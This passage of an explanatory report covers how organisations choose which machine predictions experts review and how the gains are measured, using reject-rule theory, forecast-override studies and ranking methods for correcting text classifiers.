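# Human correction of machine predictions: how expert review budgets are spent and how the gains are measured

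## What it means to correct machine predictions on a budget

A machine prediction is a program's answer about a single case, such as next month's sales of a product, the category of a legal document, the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, or whether an X-ray shows a tumour. Programs produce thousands of these answers, and some are wrong. Organisations that cannot tolerate the errors often pay experts to check the predictions. Experts are slower and more expensive than programs, so they can rarely check everything. The organisation has to decide which predictions they review, and it should find out afterwards whether the review was worth the cost. Engineers were already working on this problem in the 1950s, for machines that read the print on cheques.

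In this report, an expert is the person whose judgment may replace or confirm a prediction, whatever their job title (reviewer, planner, analyst, reader). A correction is any change an expert makes to a prediction, whether or not the new answer is right, and a confirmation is an expert's decision to leave the prediction unchanged. A harmful correction replaces a right prediction with a wrong one, or a wrong one with a worse one. A missed error is a wrong prediction that no expert looked at, or that an expert checked and left unchanged. Deferral means that the machine passes a case to the expert to decide instead. The review budget is the limit on expert effort. Most systems allocate it using an error score, which is an estimate, made before review, of the probability that a prediction is wrong. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) describes the resulting division of labour as a kind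 of triage, in which the algorithm handles some cases alone and the human effort this frees goes to the rest.

### Three reasons to ask an expert

Expert feedback can serve three aims, and the same 200 reviews would go to different cases under each of them.

The first purpose of expert review is to correct a prediction before it reaches a customer, a court or a patient. The natural candidates for review are predictions that are probably wrong and that the expert can probably fix.

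In active learning, by contrast, the expert's answer is used as a training label to improve the model. Suppose a program has misread fifty nearly identical invoices. Correcting two or three may be enough for training, since the others would teach the model little more, but all fifty need repair because fifty suppliers are waiting for the right amount. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between active learning, which uses scarce labels to improve a model, and a review queue, which determines which wrong answers users still see.

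The remaining aim is to estimate an average, such as the share of a company's contracts that contain a certain clause. This doesn't require correcting any particular case, and an average taken only from the most doubtful cases will be misleading. For example, if 10% of all predictions are wrong and an expert checks the 200 most doubtful, 60 of those may be wrong, which is 30%, or three times the true rate. To avoid this bias, the analyst needs a random sample, or at least known selection probabilities to adjust for.

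One review can serve more than one aim, since a corrected invoice is also a training label. But a selection method's success in training models is weak evidence of how many errors it would catch.

### What the budget counts

The simplest budget is a number of cases, such as 200 alerts a day or one document in twenty. Other budgets limit minutes of working time, money, or the number of labels an annotator supplies. Case counts are convenient because logs record them without extra work. Park and colleagues, for example, count every review in their main benchmark as one unit of the budget.

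Counting a review budget in cases is harmless as long as all reviews take about the same time, but often they don't. Confirming the total on an invoice takes seconds, while working out whether one contract clause overrides another can take half an hour. Doubtful predictions also plausibly take longer to check than average, since cases that are hard for the program may well be hard for the expert. A method that sends experts the hardest cases can therefore look efficient when its gains are measured per case but not when they are measured per hour.

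When cases use up different amounts of the budget, choosing which to review is a knapsack problem, in which a container of fixed size must be filled with the most valuable selection of objects of different sizes. Park and colleagues point out that ranking cases by value per unit of budget is a shortcut to a good selection but does not guarantee the best one. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* also treats the amount of effort on each case as a choice, so that time saved on easy cases can be spent on hard ones.

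### The expected gain from one review

Take a single prediction that is wrong with probability *p*, and suppose that the only goal is to have as many right answers as possible. If the prediction is wrong, the expert repairs it with probability *d*. Repair takes noticing as well as knowing the right answer, so the shortfall 1 − *d* covers errors that the expert overlooks and errors that the expert replaces with a different wrong answer. If the prediction is right, which has probability 1 − *p*, the expert spoils it with probability *h*. Reviewing the case therefore adds *p·d* right answers on average and destroys (1 − *p*)·*h*:

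expected net gain = *p·d* − (1 − *p*)·*h*

The break-even point follows in two lines. The gain is zero when *p·d* = *h* − *p·h*, hence when *p*·(*d* + *h*) = *h*, and so

break-even *p* = *h* / (*d* + *h*)

A review helps on average above this value and does harm below it, even if the expert is unpaid. The formula treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the expert's wages, so the threshold changes when real costs are included. It also changes when experts edit the answers of AI assistants.

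*h* is the easiest of the three quantities to overlook in an evaluation. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that a review workflow record four outcomes separately: an error the reviewer corrects, an error the reviewer accepts, a correct output the reviewer needlessly changes, and an ambiguous case the reviewer passes on for adjudication. The first three are enough to estimate *d* and *h* if someone also counts the correct outputs that reviewers left alone. The formula does not use the fourth. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements, but it shows formally that the upper bound on the risk stays above zero even when no errors are observed. For example, a pilot in which an expert spoils none of 100 correct answers is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an *h* of nearly 3%.

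*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always correct (*d* = 1 and *h* = 0), on the grounds that reviewer error would obscure the structural effects of thresholds, scores and budgets that the framework sets out to study. This simplification is fair for that purpose, but it moves the break-even point to zero, so review can never do damage and a larger budget is never worse than a smaller one. Studies of physicians provide some evidence on how often experts catch errors in practice.

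The value of *d* also differs from case to case, and an error score does not capture this. Park and colleagues built a benchmark of 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. One queue ranked answers by estimated risk alone. The other ranked them by the same risk score multiplied by how repairable and how serious the apparent type of error was. Both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, but the risk-only queue contained about 43 errors that could be repaired with the available evidence, while the other contained about 102. Random review would have found about 32 such errors.

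These figures call for some caution because no human took part and the repairs were simulated. A gain in this direction was also to be expected, since the type of error largely determines both the ranking weight and whether a repair counts as possible. The queue with more repairs also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because serious errors in this benchmark tend to be hard to repair. Still, the result fits the formula. Where *h* is small, the product *p·d* determines how much a review is worth, so reviewing a prediction with a high *p* and a low *d* is a poor use of an expert's time.

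### A worked example

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 predictions and gets 100 wrong, so its accuracy without review is 90%. The budget covers 200 expert reviews. The expert corrects 90% of the wrong predictions they review (*d* = 0.9) and mistakenly changes 2% of the right ones (*h* = 0.02).

If the 200 cases are chosen at random, about 20 of them are wrong. The expert corrects 18 of these but spoils 2% of the 180 correct predictions, or 3.6, for a net gain of 14.4 correct predictions. If the expert instead reviews the top 200 predictions ranked by an error score, and 60 of those are wrong, the expert corrects 54 and spoils 2.8 of the other 140, for a net gain of 51.2. The table adds two more cases.

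| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 200 at random | 20 | 18 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 91.4% |
| 200 with the highest error scores | 60 | 54 | 2.8 | 51.2 | 95.1% |
| Exactly the 100 wrong ones | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 99.0% |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 18 | 72 | 97.2% |

The same expert, doing the same number of reviews, achieves three and a half times as much in the third row as in the second. After the ranked review, 48.8 answers are still wrong. Of these, 40 are errors the expert never saw, 6 are errors the expert failed to fix, and 2.8 are right answers the expert changed to wrong ones. Improving the ranking would therefore help far more here than improving the expert's skill.

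Review repairs as many answers as it spoils when the error rate is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. The 800 predictions outside the ranked queue still contain 40 errors, a rate of 5%, so reviewing more of them would, on average, repair more answers than it spoils. But if the error score is any good, some of those predictions are very safe. If the safest 300 contain only 3 errors, reviewing them would repair 2.7 answers and spoil 5.9.

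The comparison between the second and third rows can change if the budget is measured in hours instead of cases. If a case with a high error score takes three times as long to review as an average one, the expert could check 600 random cases in the time needed for the ranked queue, for a net gain of 43.2. The ranking's advantage then shrinks from 37 answers to 8. If high-scoring cases take four times as long, random review has the larger net gain.

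### Chow's reject rule

The idea that a machine should hand over cases past some threshold goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who published on it in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation and in 1970 at IBM. Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers. The 1957 paper dealt with machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and worn print or circuit noise could leave the signal somewhere between two characters. Chow let the machine reject a character instead of reading it. He assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and derived the decision rule with the smallest expected loss. He also solved a version without losses, finding the rule that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate, which is in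 effect a review budget counted in cases.

The 1970 paper gives the rule in its familiar form. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's best guess is wrong. Accepting the guess costs *p·W*ₑ + (1 − *p*)·*W*꜀ on average, where *W*ₑ is the cost of an error and *W*꜀ that of a correct reading. Rejecting costs a fixed *W*ᵣ. Rejection is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *t*, with *t* = (*W*ᵣ − *W*꜀) / (*W*ₑ − *W*꜀)

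If the penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for a rejection and 10 for an error, the machine should reject every character that it has more than a 10% chance of misreading. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyzes the case of two classes, with a penalty of 0.2 for a rejection and 1 for an error. The machine answers "no" if the probability of "yes" is below 0.2, rejects if it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and answers "yes" if it is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

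Chow drew several consequences. Rejection seldom removes errors one for one, because some of the rejected characters would have been read correctly. Returns also diminish: the first rejects are the most doubtful characters and contain the most errors, and each further step down the ranking removes fewer. At any point on the curve of errors against rejects, the slope is −*t*. It follows that one can compute the error rate from the rejects alone. Writing *R*(*s*) for the share of cases that the machine rejects at threshold *s*,

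error rate at *t* = −∫₀ᵗ *s* d*R*(*s*)

Raising the threshold slightly at *s* admits a few more cases, each with an error probability of about *s*, and the integral adds up these expected errors. This was attractive because rejects can be counted without the human inspection needed to find errors.

All of this depends on the machine's probabilities being right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew out of Chow's work. It notes that theoretical papers often take confidence scores as given, while in practice somebody has to derive them from the model. When the estimates are off, a single threshold may no longer give the best trade-off. The survey also distinguishes rejecting a case for ambiguity, when the model cannot determine which answer fits, from rejecting it for novelty, when the case resembles nothing in the training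 data. Many common models give usable scores only for ambiguity, so they can assign high confidence to wrong answers on novel cases.

Scores can be less informative for a fixed budget than for Chow's threshold. To fill 200 review places, we only need to rank the cases correctly, and the survey notes that an accurate ranking is often enough. To know when to stop, or whether the last fifty reviews did more harm than good, we need actual probabilities and some information about the expert. Chow's model assigns a fixed penalty to sending a rejected character for a rescan or "manual inspection", and doesn't account for how the inspector then reads it.

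### The correction curve and four comparisons

A correction curve plots the quality of the final decisions against the share of cases reviewed. In the worked example, it starts at 90.0% with no reviews and ends at 97.2% once the expert has reviewed all 1,000 cases, whatever the order of review. Random review gives a straight line between these endpoints, reaching 91.4% when one fifth of the cases have been reviewed. A useful error score raises the curve to 95.1% at the same point. With perfect selection, the curve climbs to 99.0% after 100 reviews, then falls slowly as the expert changes a few right answers to wrong ones. The curve for a good real ranking may also fall towards the end, once only cases below the break-even point remain.

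The reject literature has a similar-looking plot, the accuracy-reject curve, which shows accuracy only on the cases the machine keeps. It therefore measures how well the cases were sorted, but not how well the expert corrects the ones sent for review. In the example, the machine keeps 800 cases after the ranked review and gets 760 of them right, which coincidentally is also 95%. If the expert repaired only half of the errors, accuracy over all 1,000 cases would drop to 92.7%, while accuracy on the kept cases would stay at 95%.

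A fair evaluation needs four reference points. The first is the machine alone, which is needed to tell whether review improved anything. The second is the expert alone, deciding every case without the machine. In the example this gives 97.2%, on the strong assumption that seeing the machine's answer does not influence the expert, and it takes five times as many reviews. The third is a random selection of cases with the same number of reviews, which separates the benefit of choosing cases well from the benefit of having an expert at all. Of the 51.2 answers gained in the example, 14.4 would have come from reviewing any 200 cases. The fourth is perfect selection, which is unachievable but shows how much a better error score could improve the result.

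*PairAudit* (2026) compares rankings of cases in network-attack data by the net corrections each produces within the same review capacity. In one scenario, the average rose from about 225 with the existing ranking to about 328 with the new one. The new method's preliminary reviews counted toward its budget, since leaving them out would have overstated the gain.

All four reference points require correct answers obtained independently of the expert being tested. Many workplaces have none and treat the expert's decisions as the truth. Every correction then counts as a repair and every confirmation as proof that the machine was right, so the measured *d* is 1 and the measured *h* is 0 regardless of the expert's skill.

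## Demand planners who override sales forecasts

A demand planner estimates how much of each product a company's customers will buy. Typically, a program first projects past sales forward, and the planner may then change the projection, for example because the program has no data on next month's promotion. The company orders stock based on the final number. Actual sales figures arrive a few weeks later and show how far off the projection and the final number were, so the company doesn't have to ask an expert for the right answer. However, these figures understate demand when a shop runs out of stock.

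Planners decide for themselves which forecasts to change, rather than following an error score, and their budget is working time. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe how differently four British-based companies used it. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the forecasts. At a retailer, four forecasters faced more than 26,000 forecasts a week and changed about 8%, or some 500 per person. A pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, then tire and accept the rest with little scrutiny. This is only an anecdote, but if it is typical, the order of the agenda partly determines which forecasts get the planners' attention.

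### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the error before an adjustment minus the error after it, for the same products and periods. A positive value means the adjustment helped. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for forecasting sales of medicines, requires the company to keep the earlier forecasts as well as the final one. Doherty (2024) describes the purpose of forecast value added as eliminating waste by evaluating each point at which people touch the forecast.

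In the table below, the first row uses an example from Fildes and Goodwin, and the other rows are invented.

| Product | Program's forecast | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Error before | Error after | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| B | 400 | 550 | 520 | 120 | 30 | +90 |
| C | 300 | 305 | 290 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| D | 200 | 150 | 160 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
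| Total | | | | 190 | 125 | +65 |

The planner removed about a third of the total error but made two of the four forecasts worse. Studies of planners report both kinds of figure. For products A and C, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high, which Fildes and Goodwin call a wrong-sided adjustment. Such an adjustment always increases the error. An adjustment in the right direction increases the error only if it overshoots so far that the new forecast is further from actual sales than the old one.

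Comparing the planner with the machine alone on this measure takes no extra data, since the program's forecast exists for every product. Comparing the planner's selection with a random one would take more, because results on the forecasts they changed don't show how they would have done with the others. A positive value added therefore doesn't show that they picked the right forecasts to change. Comparing planners with each other is also risky. *Phorecaster365* warns that some reviewers may receive harder cases, in which case a link between overrides and errors doesn't show that the reviewer caused the errors.

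### The size and direction of adjustments

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analysed more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from the four companies. On average, planners improved accuracy in three of them. Fildes and Goodwin put the overall share of adjusted forecasts at 75%. This figure must weight some companies more than others, because the retailer adjusted only 8% of its forecasts, and a simple average could reach 75% only if two companies had adjusted nearly all of theirs.

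In the three non-retail companies, adjustments lowered the mean absolute percentage error (the average miss as a percentage of actual sales) by 3.6 percentage points. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more than a third of them went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that removing half of the increases made in the wrong direction would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. If the planners had made only their downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points rather than 3.6.

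I don't think that last figure justifies banning increases, and neither do Fildes and Goodwin, who call a ban unrealistic for most companies. The measure favours low forecasts. If a product sells 10 units, a forecast of 50 is off by 400%, but a forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100%. A company that refused to raise any forecast would also run short of stock during promotions.

The retailer's results looked much worse. Upward adjustments raised its percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than expected sales, so they might raise a sound forecast of 500 units to 550. Such adjustments counted as harmful when scored as forecasts, but they may have been sensible as stock levels. Nobody at the company had worked out what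 risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether the adjustments led to overstocking.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and applied the same analysis to all of them. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias (a tendency to err in one direction) for only just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets. Upward adjustments again did worse than downward ones, and large downward adjustments did particularly well. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to react to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting sales.

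The same study also tested a debiasing procedure. In its simplest form, debiasing means measuring how far past adjusted forecasts ran too high or too low and correcting new ones by that amount. The procedure improved the adjusted forecasts, which implies that the planners kept making the same mistake, because debiasing can't work otherwise.

### Two experiments on merchants' overrides

To measure accuracy, an analyst only needs the two forecasts and the sales. Profit is harder, because a shop stocks one quantity and never finds out what it would have earned with another. Two field experiments at retailers of spare parts got around this by letting the merchants' overrides stand in some cases and ignoring them in others. (Merchants, or buyers, are the employees who decide what the shops stock.)

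*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a program that flagged poorly selling car parts for removal from particular stores. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the program's choices and kept the parts on the shelf. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

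In the later experiment, merchants could change the sales forecast used by an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that these adjustments raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

| | Removal experiment (2020) | Forecast experiment (2025) |
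|---|---|---|
| What merchants overrode | Advice to remove a product from a store | The forecast fed into an inventory algorithm |
| Who then set the stock | The merchant | The algorithm |
| Average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where overrides paid most | New products (over 23%) | New products, high-margin products, large suppliers |
| Where they lost money | Mature and declining products | Some groups of low-margin products |

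Both experiments reached similar results for new products, but they differ on whether overrides help on average. George Mason University attributes the overall loss in the removal experiment to the product mix, since the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline. But the mix cannot explain why the forecast experiment had a different result, because only 521 of its 17,476 products (about 3%) were new and overrides still helped on average. A more plausible explanation is how much of the decision the override replaces. When a merchant changes a forecast, the algorithm still weighs that forecast against the cost of stock, whereas refusing a removal replaces the whole decision. The parts flagged for removal were also slow sellers by design, so overrides to keep them had poor odds of success. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so this remains a guess.

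The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues also shows that the gains were uneven across products. They sorted the products into ten equal groups by the previous year's gross margin. Overrides clearly raised profit in the top three groups and clearly lowered it in the third and fourth from the bottom. The top group alone earned 62% of the gross margin. Kesavan and colleagues then added up the gains group by group, starting with the group where overrides were most profitable, which produces something very close to a correction curve. The best fifth of the products account for 97% of the total gain. The cumulative gain peaks at 110% of the total with 60% of the products included, then falls back to 100% as the groups where overrides lowered profit are added. Because the ranking uses the results of the experiment itself, the curve looks better than it would if the groups had been ranked in advance.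 However, the three groups that gained most from overrides also had the three highest margins, which a company knows before it assigns any reviews.

### Why accuracy and profit can part

Suppose a car part earns $40 when it sells and costs $5 to keep in stock for the season. A forecast that is ten units too low can lose $400 in sales, while an equally inaccurate forecast that is ten units too high costs $50. The gap is wide for car parts because customers who need a working car won't wait for a back order. A planner can therefore make money by deliberately forecasting a little high, even if the forecasts become less accurate, which is roughly what the forecasters at the British retailer were trying to do.

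Average error can also hide the effects of overrides. For established products in the forecast experiment, the mean squared error was almost the same under automation (2.26) as with merchants involved (2.25). However, overrides seem to have reduced the error for the high-margin half and increased it for the low-margin half, though neither change is statistically firm. These changes cancelled out because the average gives every product equal weight, regardless of its margin. Profit depends on margin, and it rose in the high-margin half.

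Overrides raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for products from small ones, but Kesavan and colleagues could not detect an improvement in forecast accuracy in either group. A company that judged its merchants by accuracy alone would therefore have missed part of what they contributed.

### Private information, optimism and the urge to intervene

The usual argument for letting people override a forecast is that they know things the program doesn't. Kesavan and colleagues turn this into a test. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the merchant's change to the forecast. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance is

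Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2·Cov(ε, η)

Every round of adjustments adds Var(η), the scatter of the merchants' own changes. The total only goes down if the last term outweighs it, which requires

Cov(ε, η) < −½·Var(η)

Merchants reduce the variance of the forecast error only if they cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low reliably enough to make up for the noise they add. In the experiment, Var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181, so the variance of the error fell by about 1,768. If the covariance had been −1,000, the forecasts would have become worse even though the merchants still knew something useful.

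Merchants also changed the average forecast by only 0.32, so they were not simply shifting every forecast up or down. This is good evidence that they knew something the algorithm's forecasts did not reflect. I don't think it shows that the knowledge was strictly private, because a better algorithm might have found some of the same patterns in the company's data.

An independent retailer could plausibly learn about demand for new products from its suppliers. According to George Mason University, car dealers handle replacement parts during the warranty period and buy them from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see early which parts are in demand. The retailer has no sales history for these parts, but its buyers talk to suppliers constantly. In the forecast experiment, overrides cut the squared error for new products by about 60%.

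Many planners may have no such contacts, and others may have useful information but handle it badly, which could explain the weak evidence of private information in the 147,000 pooled forecasts. In the two experiments of *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters received a baseline forecast, the average sales increase from promotions and further details about the current promotion. The details distracted them from the average, and they misread what the details meant. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which people saw an algorithm's predictions while forecasting demand for 20 products. They tended to blend their own number with the algorithm's, whether or not they knew anything extra about the product, and this raised the prediction error by 20% to 61%. When the researchers steered participants towards departing from the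 algorithm only because of private information, error fell by 34%.

Optimism explains a different problem, the poor results of upward adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin checked whether planners had predicted the right sales increase but in the wrong month, and found no evidence of this. They favor the explanation that planners are influenced by the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

But the direction of overrides also depends on who is putting pressure on the planner. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe a car-parts retailer that supplies both its own stores and independent ones. When managers overrode the stocking model, they lowered its recommendation 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent ones, in line with the wishes of owners who were careful with cash and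 suspected the model was a sales ploy. Optimism can't explain these downward overrides, which led to worse stocking decisions because the rejected products would often have sold.

In one product category in the same study, needless overrides were much more common than missed errors. Managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions. Choi and colleagues judge that in 38% of all decisions, or roughly four overrides in five, managers overrode it when they probably shouldn't have. In about 10% of decisions, managers left the model alone when a change might have helped. Merchants in the forecast experiment also intervened often, changing the forecast for 82% of established products with high margins and 79% of those with low margins, although only the high-margin changes were worth the effort. Their changes were larger for high-margin products (17% on average, against 13%), so they did take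 some account of the stakes.

Each of the three explanations covers only part of the behavior. Private information explains overrides for new parts, optimism explains the asymmetry between increases and decreases, and the urge to intervene explains the number of changes. In a conference abstract, Fildes and Goodwin mention another trigger, a large error in the previous forecast. If that error was due to chance, it doesn't justify changing the next forecast.

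### When the forecast comes from machine learning

The classic reason to override a statistical forecast is that it leaves out a promotion. Machine-learning systems often take promotions, weather and holidays as inputs, which removes some of the planner's advantage. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* summarises a 2022 study by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl of 30 million forecasts at a large European grocery retailer. Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of the changes helped. Some planners adjusted for discounts or weather that the system had already included, counting the effect twice. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast for a product in one store on one day, were common and often wrong. Decreases were rarer and more accurate. When planners had information that was unavailable to the system, such as a local event or a competitor's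 plans, the chance of a better forecast rose above 70%.

More recent work provides little evidence on whether human overrides of such systems still help. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day field experiment with a learned inventory model at the Chinese retailer JD.com in September 2025. Managers prioritized products whose automated orders people rarely changed, so that human intervention would not confound the comparison. That makes sense for testing the model, but it leaves out the products where overrides matter most. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) address the question more directly in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*. Their retail field experiment distinguishes full automation, automation that people can adjust, and augmentation, and they propose that the best forecast depends on the prediction's uncertainty and time horizon.

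Other researchers are automating the planner's job. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a language-model agent revise the baseline forecast, but limits what the agent may change and requires evidence for each change. *JudgeCast* (2026) also adjusts forecasts automatically, and it makes mistakes similar to those of human planners. Some adjustments go in the wrong direction. Others worsen a forecast that was already close, because earlier periods with similar conditions had needed a correction and this one didn't. A program has no need to justify a salary or please the sales department, so those motives can't explain all such mistakes. Some happen because planners and programs act on evidence that is right only on average.

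### What to do about small adjustments

A little arithmetic shows why small adjustments achieve so little. Suppose a planner moves a forecast by *a* units, and the forecast is off by at least that much. If the direction is right, the error shrinks by *a*; if it is wrong, the error grows by *a*. With a probability *q* of choosing the right direction, the average gain is

*q·a* − (1 − *q*)·*a* = (2*q* − 1)·*a*

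A planner who moves forecasts by 10 units and gets the direction right 60% of the time reduces the error by an average of 2 units per adjustment. At 50%, the average reduction is zero and the time spent adjusting is wasted. Small adjustments in the right direction rarely overshoot, so the finding that small adjustments often damaged accuracy suggests that planners were often close to guessing the direction.

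Forbidding adjustments below, say, 10% seems to me a reasonable way to save time, and it puts little accuracy at risk. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, likewise concludes that many organisations would forecast better if they limited their adjustments. But the size of an adjustment is only a rough sign that the planner has a good reason for it. Fildes and Goodwin think large adjustments did well because planners needed courage to make them, and so reserved them for cases where they had reliable information. A planner who acts on a hunch and raises the adjustment from 5% to 12% to get past the limit has gained no information, and the grocery data show that large increases can be badly wrong.

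The evidence supports a rule based on reasons better than one based on size. Under such a rule, planners change a forecast only when they can name relevant information that the program lacks, and they write that reason down. In the survey, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people only how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction for what they alone know, instead of asking for a complete forecast. It proves in a theoretical model that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error.

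A company can also check the overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments on managers who could override a pricing algorithm. The managers' interventions varied greatly in quality and could reduce profit, especially those predicted beforehand to be likely to do badly. A retailer with such predictions could accept most overrides and ask for a second look at the doubtful ones.

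## Reviewers who check automatically classified documents

In semi-automated text classification, a program called a classifier labels a whole collection of documents, and reviewers then read part of it and correct the wrong labels. Someone has to read a document to find out whether its label is wrong, whereas a sales forecast can eventually be checked against sales figures. The documents are ranked, so reviewers can start at the top and stop when their time runs out. In the survey *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani considers such arrangements useful for critical work in which a classifier alone would do much worse than an expert, for instance because the training documents are poor or don't resemble the new ones.

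The simplest ranking starts with the labels the classifier is least certain of. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) chose training examples this way and called the method uncertainty sampling. A person labels the few texts whose estimated probability of belonging to a category is closest to 50%, the program retrains on all the labels, and the cycle repeats. Lewis and Gale tested it on Associated Press headlines, in categories that each contained less than half a percent of the items. The method cut the number of labels needed to reach a given quality by a factor of up to 500. Random sampling does badly with such rare categories because, if one text in 1,000 belongs, 500 randomly chosen texts will usually include none that do.

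Uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning, ranks documents by how unsure the classifier is about their labels. Berardi, Esuli and Sebastiani showed in *A utility-theoretic ranking method for semi-automated text classification* (2012) that this is generally not the best way to choose which labels to correct in a finished collection, because some corrections improve the final result more than others, depending on how the organisation measures quality.

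### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a classifier looks for documents about one subject. A true positive (TP) is a document on the subject that the classifier labels as such, and a true negative (TN) is one off the subject that it leaves out. A false positive (FP) is a document it wrongly includes, and a false negative (FN) is one it wrongly leaves out. Three measures use these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

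recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the documents included by the classifier that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that it includes. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Researchers prefer F1 to accuracy for rare subjects. If 1% of documents are relevant, a classifier that includes nothing is 99% accurate, but its recall is zero.

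The first row of the table uses counts from an example by Berardi and colleagues. The other rows show the effect of a single correction.

| | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 50% | 0.286 |
| One false positive repaired | 10 | 29 | 20 | 41 | 25.6% | 33.3% | 51% | 0.290 |
| One false negative repaired | 11 | 30 | 19 | 40 | 26.8% | 36.7% | 51% | 0.310 |

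Both repairs raise accuracy by one point, but repairing the false negative raises F1 by 0.024 and repairing the false positive by only 0.004. The formula shows why. Repairing a false positive takes 1 off the denominator, while repairing a false negative adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. Dividing one gain by the other gives roughly

(TP + FP + FN) / TP

which is 6 here (5.8 exactly). If the classifier had found 900 documents correctly with 50 errors of each kind, the ratio would be only 1.1. The type of error therefore matters most for subjects that the classifier handles badly.

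### Ranking by what a correction is worth

The extended version of the 2012 paper, *Utility-Theoretic Ranking for Semi-Automated Text Classification* (2015), fully describes the alternative. For each document, the program multiplies the probability that the label is wrong by the F1 gain from correcting that type of error. Berardi and colleagues average this gain over all errors of the type so that it stays constant during the review. In the example, correcting all 20 false negatives would raise F1 from 0.286 to 0.667, an average gain of 0.019 per document. Correcting all 30 false positives would raise it to 0.5, an average gain of 0.007 per document.

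An included document might have a 40% chance of being mislabeled, and an excluded one a 20% chance. Ranking by uncertainty puts the included document first. But its expected gain is 0.4 × 0.007, or about 0.003, and the excluded document's is 0.2 × 0.019, or about 0.004, so the utility-theoretic ranking puts the excluded document first. When a document can have several labels, the program adds up the expected gains over all categories, and the reviewer checks every label in one reading.

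In practice, nobody knows the counts before the review, so Berardi and colleagues estimated them by cross-validation. They split the training documents into ten parts, trained on nine, counted the errors on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They also tried recalculating the gains after every correction, because the gain from repairing a false negative in the example falls from 0.024 for the first to 0.015 for the twentieth. Recalculating made no statistically significant difference in seven of ten comparisons, and on the largest collection it took about 500 seconds instead of 10.

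### How much the ranking helped

To compare rankings, Berardi and colleagues define error as *E* = 1 − F1 and measure how much of it a reviewer has removed after reading *n* of *N* documents:

error reduction = (*E*(0) − *E*(*n*)) / *E*(0)

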